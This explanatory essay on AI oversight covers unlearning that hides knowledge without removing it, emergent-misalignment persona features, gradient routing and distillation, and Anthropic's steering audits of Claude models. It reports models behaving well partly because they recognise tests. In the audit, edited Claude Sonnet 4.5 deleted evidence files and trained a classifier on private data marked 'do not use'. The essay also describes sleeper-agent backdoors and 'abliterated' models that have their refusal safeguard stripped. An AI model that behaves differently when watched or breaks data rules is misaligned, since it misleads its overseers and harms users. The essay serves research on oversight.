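Two checks make these results more convincing. Deeb and Roger generated random birthdays for invented people and retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the set. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2 percent, so the retraining was not just teaching the answers. They also built a model in which they knew the information was still stored, by training it to learn the birthdays in its early layers and then suppressing them using only the later ones. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays rose from 35 percent after unlearning to 83 percent after retraining.

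The only encouraging result also came from the birthdays. When the experimenters taught the model these facts in a short extra round of training and then tried to remove them, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35 percent, not far above what guessing would give. RMU's rate was still high. Facts that a model learns late may therefore be easier to remove. If so, researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts will tend to overestimate how well it works on old ones. Faults such as the goblin habit may also be easier to remove, if habits behave like facts in this respect.

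A high recovery rate shows that a method hid the facts, but a low rate does not prove that it removed them, because the method could have hidden each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on some facts would then not recover the others. The test also can't be used on skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

Later studies mostly agree. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes changes made after pretraining as often shallow or brittle, and *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) argues that methods relying only on ordinary training deactivate unwanted abilities without removing them. At Microsoft Research, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, found that models could appear to have forgotten information on standard tests but still reveal it when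 the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests. That is the highest figure rather than a typical one, but the method is open to every user because it requires prompts rather than retraining.

### Finding the hidden knowledge inside the network

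These tests all work from the outside. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that had already been trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge. The figures below come from a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

The researchers scored each model in two ways. In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. The other test leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of the four answers. Suppose unlearning makes a model reply "A" to every question about cybersecurity. It will score about 25 percent on the usual test, the same as random guessing. But it may still give the text of the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong one 0.001, in which case the second test would mark it correct.

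Something similar happened in 14 of the 23 models. These 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, while guessing would do so only 25 percent of the time. Yet some of the 23 models scored close to 25 percent on the usual test.

The knowledge was hidden in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the computation that followed, much as RMU's junk does. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that particular inputs trigger. In others, including those trained to unlearn by gradient ascent (gradient difference without the protective term), the answer seemed to form midway through the layers, and the model suppressed it just before the output. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some suppressed answers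 rank first again.

The unlearning methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test relied on a trigger, which works only when the model recognises the subject. A developer who chose a method by its score on that test would therefore tend to choose one with a good trigger.

The remaining nine models may still have the knowledge. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer came first only 32 to 47 percent of the time. That rose to between 72 and 84 percent when the researchers reversed a single overall shift that unlearning had caused in the activations. If they measured this on the same questions, the K-FADE and CUT models were among the nine, and more than 14 models still had the knowledge.

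An editor could try to remove a fact by changing the neurons that support it, but there may be many of them. For 15 of the 18 facts in their companion study, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the answer. When they changed the neurons that help recall García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges. An overseer who expected "I don't know" would have to watch for plausible wrong answers instead. Some of the changed neurons may also support other facts, as the "John" neuron does.

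Other researchers have tried to separate the knowledge before deleting it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) splits a model's weights into more readable components, edits those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and reassembles the weights. An attempt with sparse autoencoders was less encouraging. According to an abstract published by MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, changing several features at once could unlearn several topics, but the side effects were as large as RMU's or larger. Methods that edit only the MLPs may also miss knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors a model starts from when it reads a word. The best results for an edit made after training are probably still those of Guo and colleagues, whose edits to the layers that look up facts let only about 20 percent of the information return.

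### Can a bad tendency be removed?

Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can cause broad misbehaviour, known as *emergent misalignment*. For tendencies, the closest parallel to unlearning is OpenAI's research on why this happens. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice in a single field such as health or law. One version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

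They applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model's middle layer before and after the bad training to see what had changed. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model along each one. Ten of these controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer in the style of a comically evil character, while the badly trained models' misbehaviour was suppressed when they were steered away from it.

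The researchers used the strongest steering that left no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent, a limit far too loose for a public chatbot. The ten features controlled different things. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. A feature for sarcasm and satire did make factual errors more frequent, so an operator who suppressed only the toxic persona would still have to check for the sarcasm feature.

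Suppressing a feature does not delete what the feature represents. The personas seem to come from pretraining, so the bad examples strengthened something the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting the relevant directions from models before any bad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. Steering individual features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. Shone and Dunlap also found that further training reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A repaired model therefore probably still contains the villain persona, as the original did.

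Wang and colleagues also repaired the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code by training it a little more. After 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. With 120 examples of correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misbehaviour while leaving more of the original habit in place. A company that tested only for misaligned answers would have thought the two repairs almost equally good.

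Such quick repair helps an operator with a misbehaving model, but it is also a reason to doubt that the repair removes the persona. If 120 examples can switch a persona off, later training might easily switch it on again. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment, and other tendencies have proved much harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained models to be secretly malicious, and the deception survived their best attempts at safety training.

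Internal measurements can reveal a tendency that a behavioural test misses. When 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the model scored zero for misalignment until the share of bad examples was larger. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive in other ways. They knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved openly, and an overseer facing a new fault would not have such models to learn from.

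### Preparing for removal during training

Knowledge is hard to remove largely because training has already spread it through the network. The most direct way to avoid this is *data filtering*, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training text. Filtering succeeds almost automatically by Deeb and Roger's definition, because the weights can't depend on a fact the model never encountered, unless other text reveals it. Anthropic experimented in 2025 with filtering out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights anyone can download. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool finds.

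Filtering the training data is expensive because the developer has to sort an enormous amount of text before training, then train the model again to fix any gap found later. It also produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wanted one version for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models.

*Gradient routing* is meant to avoid training two. *Gradient Routing* (2024) defines it as applying masks to the gradients during training, so that the developer controls which part of the network learns from which data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. It adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. Training then treats the two kinds of text differently:

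| Text | General weights | Virology module |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Learn as usual | Not the place where virology accumulates |
| Virology | Help to predict the text but stay frozen | Learns |

After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which should remove most of the model's virology knowledge. With four such modules, each kept or deleted, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

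The experimenters tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering did, with no loss in general performance. When they retrained the models on a small amount of the removed material, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while knowledge suppressed by an unlearning method was easy to restore. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and having the module made a bigger difference in larger models.

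Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any Claude model. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone with a task. Some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with ordinary knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them. As with concept bottleneck models, someone has to name the subjects before training starts.

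*Distillation after unlearning* does not require such foresight. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested an idealised form of unlearning by training a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of further training could still undo the unlearning, because the model's outputs had changed but its weights still held what it had learned before. They then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model. The student acquired the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted abilities, because it started with none of the old knowledge and the teacher's outputs did not pass any on.

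Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which starts the student as a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly overwritten by noise. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge but leave the student more to relearn. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

Distillation may not remove a bad tendency as well as it removes an ability. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 study listed on Anthropic's blog, found that training on well-behaved reasoning written by a misaligned model can make the student model misaligned. A tendency can apparently pass through outputs that look harmless, so a developer would have to test the student for it separately.

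| Method | When the developer must choose what to remove | Main cost | What happens under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning a finished model | After training | A short extra round of training | Most pretrained facts return |
| Distillation after unlearning | After training | Training a student on the model's outputs | Much harder to reverse than unlearning alone |
| Data filtering | Before training | Sorting the text, and one full training run per version | Resists well, and serves as the standard for GRAM |
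| GRAM | Before training | Sorting the text and adding modules, but one run for all versions | About as resistant as filtering, up to 5 billion weights |

### When is it enough to hide something?

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing information. Making it hard enough to reach may be sufficient. Someone who uses a chatbot through a company's website can't retrain it or reset its neurons, so she could not carry out most of the recoveries in these experiments. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods which act only while a model runs preserve its general abilities, although they may leave the underlying knowledge intact. An operator who needs to stop a dangerous answer from appearing quickly has good reason to use such a method.

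This argument holds only if users cannot change the weights and the hiding withstands anything they can type. The first condition fails once a model's weights are published or stolen, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model and the company cannot recall the copies. It also fails when a company keeps the weights but lets customers fine-tune the model. Li and colleagues argued for unlearning in closed models, including those that customers can fine-tune. After each customer's fine-tuning, the company would at least have to test the model again, and would probably have to repeat the unlearning.

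The second condition is harder to check because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger cite work in which changing the format of the questions recovered information from an unlearned model. RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people who wrote their own prompts got past it. The Microsoft study supports the same conclusion. A company that relies on an edit that only hides knowledge should therefore assume that some users will recover it, and keep the output filters and monitoring it would have needed without the edit.

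Hiding a tendency is riskier than hiding a fact, because a tendency can resurface without anyone looking for it. Dangerous facts mostly come out when somebody asks for them, and an operator can watch for such requests. A tendency may return when the company trains the next version, just as edits to facts sometimes vanish after light training on unrelated questions. It may also return when an ordinary conversation runs longer than any in the tests, as happened when Bing's users kept talking to its chatbot.

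## Have internal edits helped people oversee advanced models?

Most experiments on internal edits use small open models, but companies can also edit their own commercial models. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of editing its models, first for a public demonstration and later to check models before release.

### A chatbot obsessed with a bridge

For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had amplified a single feature, one normally active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. In one example from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a user asked how to spend ten dollars, and the chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that the chatbot's first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate".

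Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, but its effect on behaviour was imprecise, because the model mentioned the bridge in most replies whether or not it was relevant. By the five tests, the edit had high efficacy and very little specificity. The low specificity didn't matter in a demonstration that only had to show that the feature controls what it appears to represent. Anthropic said the same technique could change features related to deception or dangerous code. A year later, it used steering to check whether it could trust its own safety tests.

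### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model in 2025, reports results on 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something wrong. The model took none of these opportunities, but in more than 80 percent of its answers it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The perfect score could mean that the model was well behaved, or that it behaved well because it recognised the tests. Running more honeypots of the same kind could not distinguish these explanations, so the auditors tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested.

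The auditors first looked for features that had become more active on such scenarios during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* names two of them, "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The auditors also made steering vectors from pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence placed the assistant in a conversation with a user and the second placed it in a simulated conversation for testing. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn and counted its remarks about tests and its misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence. They repeated this on two other sets of scenarios.

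| Scenarios | Remarks about a test, unedited | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, highest rate after an edit | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing each direction made the remarks much rarer. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent, and for a few it rose further. In one scenario, the model has been passing its employer's techniques to students, and during a maintenance window it can delete the files without leaving a record. The unedited model refused to delete them and promised to be open about what had happened. With one direction suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

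Steering can make a model misbehave by damaging it, so the auditors also steered the model along ten random features at the same strength. This reduced the model's remarks about tests less than the original steering did, and it produced no misaligned actions. If random steering caused misbehaviour 8 percent of the time, the chance of seeing none in 100 answers would be about 1 in 4,000. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the largest effects, but it could still explain a rate of 1 percent, which is a single answer.

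The controls do not rule out every kind of damage from the edit. The edited model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which models rarely do when they misbehave in these scenarios without steering. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. A direction could also mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely because the sentence pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct, but it could not rule it out.

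The figure of 8 to 9 percent is also a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in real use. The auditors set the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the text coherent, and the figure is the highest from several steering directions. In a separate check, they used 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model to test whether the features matter without steering. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly.

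That earlier version was more sensitive to the edits, and in some cases it misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement during training. It added that the effect could occur without scheming, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles.

The auditors also steered the model, less strongly, in longer conversations run by an AI auditor across 50 scenarios. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour clearly more than steering with random features did. In one conversation, the edited model trained a classifier on private user data marked "do not use", while writing that this violated the policy. The edited model mostly misbehaved by following harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own.

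The edit made the model worse, so it would have failed as a repair, but it was useful for oversight. It showed the auditors that the model's good conduct partly depended on recognising tests, which they could not tell from the score of 0 in 100.

### The same test on later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. Tim Hua, who was working on similar experiments, reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering again reduced the remarks about tests but this time had little effect on misaligned actions. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots, but it trained Opus 4.5 on ordinary chats in which a user's problem had a convenient, unethical solution. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but Hua guesses, without much confidence, that its good behaviour depended less on thinking it was being tested.

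The weaker effect could also mean that the edit left much of the recognition in place. Hua points out that Anthropic steered at only one layer and that the model still made some remarks about tests. He would trust the result more if the remarks had fallen to zero. A commenter replied that even zero remarks might mislead, because the steering could be suppressing the model's tendency to mention its suspicions rather than the suspicions themselves. Hua thinks the two would probably fall together, especially when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the remarks, but counting remarks can't show whether they do.

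In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. To learn whether an edit has removed a model's suspicion that it is being tested or only stopped the model from mentioning it, an auditor needs a way to detect when the model recognises a test without saying so.

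### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used for this purpose. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The first, V, receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, R, receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce

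loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. Text that leaves out something important about h makes the reconstruction worse. The finished autoencoders captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the loss requires V to write readable or truthful text, so the researchers first trained it on summaries written by another Claude model, and it mostly kept to their style.

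The tool helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's text mentioned that language well before the answer began, and often before the prompt contained any reasonable clue. The auditors therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they found such examples. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate method of tracing causes through the network supported this.

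An auditor can also edit the text and see whether the behaviour follows. The change in the text gives a steering vector,

d = R(edited text) − R(original text)

which the auditor adds to the activations at one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model normally rhymed it with "rabbit", and the autoencoder's text at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits with mice, the carrots with cheese and "habit" with "house". With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

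Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered the model a small reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text, the model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random push, although the edit named no number. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

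The autoencoder also found signs of evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer as showing awareness if the autoencoder's text for any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5 percent of answers met this standard on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The rate for real programming sessions was 4 percent. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the rate. Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the rate in the expected direction, but that is weaker evidence, because the autoencoder's text may just have described the vector that the researchers had added.

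In another trial, AI agents had to find the hidden aim of a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward. Agents with a sparse autoencoder could succeed without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons can also help an auditor find hidden behaviour when the auditor compares a retrained model with the original.

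An auditor still has to verify the text that natural language autoencoders produce, because it often contains false claims about what the model has read. For example, it may identify the right dynasty in a passage but name a king who does not appear there. The themes are more reliable than the details, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. The autoencoders are also slow, generating about 500 tokens for each activation, so auditors can apply them only to parts of a long conversation.

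### Can a model notice the edit?

An audit that suppresses evaluation awareness relies on the edited model behaving as it would with no evidence of a test. But chatbot users cannot alter a model's activations, so a model that detected the edit would have new evidence that it was being tested. It might then behave better than it would in real use, and the audit would underestimate the risk.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice such changes. He added the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and checked what the model reported about its internal state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. They sometimes noticed the addition and named the concept, but the ability was highly unreliable. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports a success rate of about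 one in five and no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept.

An edit may also leave signs inside a model that do not appear in its answers. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had added a concept, while its middle layers contained a clear signal that someone had. The signal faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection could work, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

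These results do not necessarily mean that models inspect their own states. A strong push might make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including "do you detect an injected thought?" *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by asking unrelated factual questions after the same push, and concludes that current open models show no introspection. Shiller's review *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and found the evidence "fairly messy". Explanations that need no introspection accounted for much of it. Shiller considers the question open for the most capable commercial models, which outsiders cannot test in this way, and thinks their developers should have to show that these models differ.

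Even if Shiller is right about introspection, auditors have a problem because a general disturbance could change a model's answers about tests without the model recognising the cause. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives some reassurance, because random features made the model mention tests less often. A model that took the disturbance as evidence of a test would be expected to mention them more. But the Qwen result is a reason not to rely entirely on what a model says, and auditors will need to repeat the check as models improve.

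### How much does an overseer need to understand?

Anthropic's auditors learned something useful about Sonnet 4.5 without knowing how the network recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the audit as an example of simple steering doing better than more complex methods. Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks earlier that year. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead.

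His team's new approach, set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is to choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers should design something more complicated only if those fail. The team still welcomes exploration driven by curiosity, provided it has a time limit and ends with a practical task to check the findings. Results from internal edits give this view a good deal of support. Prompting did best in the AxBench comparison, and Barry's linear program matched most of what GPT-6 Astra achieved.

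Defenders of the older ambition object to the time limit more than to the tests. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that comparison with simple baselines favours methods that improve a score over those that produce understanding. The objection extends to natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may be made up.

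The two sides are partly judging different things. McCoy and colleagues' theory of how a model represents sums let them predict the results of their edits. A user could have obtained the same answers by typing different sums, so the experiment achieved little by the pragmatic standard. But it is one of the best results available for an overseer who wants to know what an edit will do before making it. The pragmatic approach is better for auditing a model that a company plans to release next month, but it offers less hope of predicting an edit's effects in untested situations.

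### Edits as experiments and edits as repairs

Anthropic's audits used edits to test hypotheses, and the published evidence supports this use much more strongly than using edits to repair a model's behaviour. An experimental edit has to last only as long as the test, and its side effects matter only if they could produce the result by themselves, which researchers check with random controls. An edit that changes a rhyme word from "rabbit" to "mouse" half the time can still be good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme. A repair has to work in nearly every conversation, leave other behaviour unchanged and survive further training.

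Some lasting edits are popular. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction for refusal so that the model will agree to almost any request. Some have millions of downloads. These edits are effective, but their purpose is to remove a safeguard, and the people who make them have little reason to check what else has changed.

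In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues then tried to use steering to repair 16 models of up to 8 billion weights that contained backdoors. Anthropic had earlier found that a simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. Steering along a direction built from that probe's questions worked no better than random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the text that triggers the backdoor did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor does not know that text. Multiple-choice tests also missed some of the damage steering did to the models' written answers.

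Anthropic's own practice follows the same division. It traced Opus 4.6's unexpected use of Russian to the training data, and between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 it changed the training instead of releasing a model with a steering vector attached. It did offer the public one edited Claude, which talked about the Golden Gate Bridge, but only for a day.
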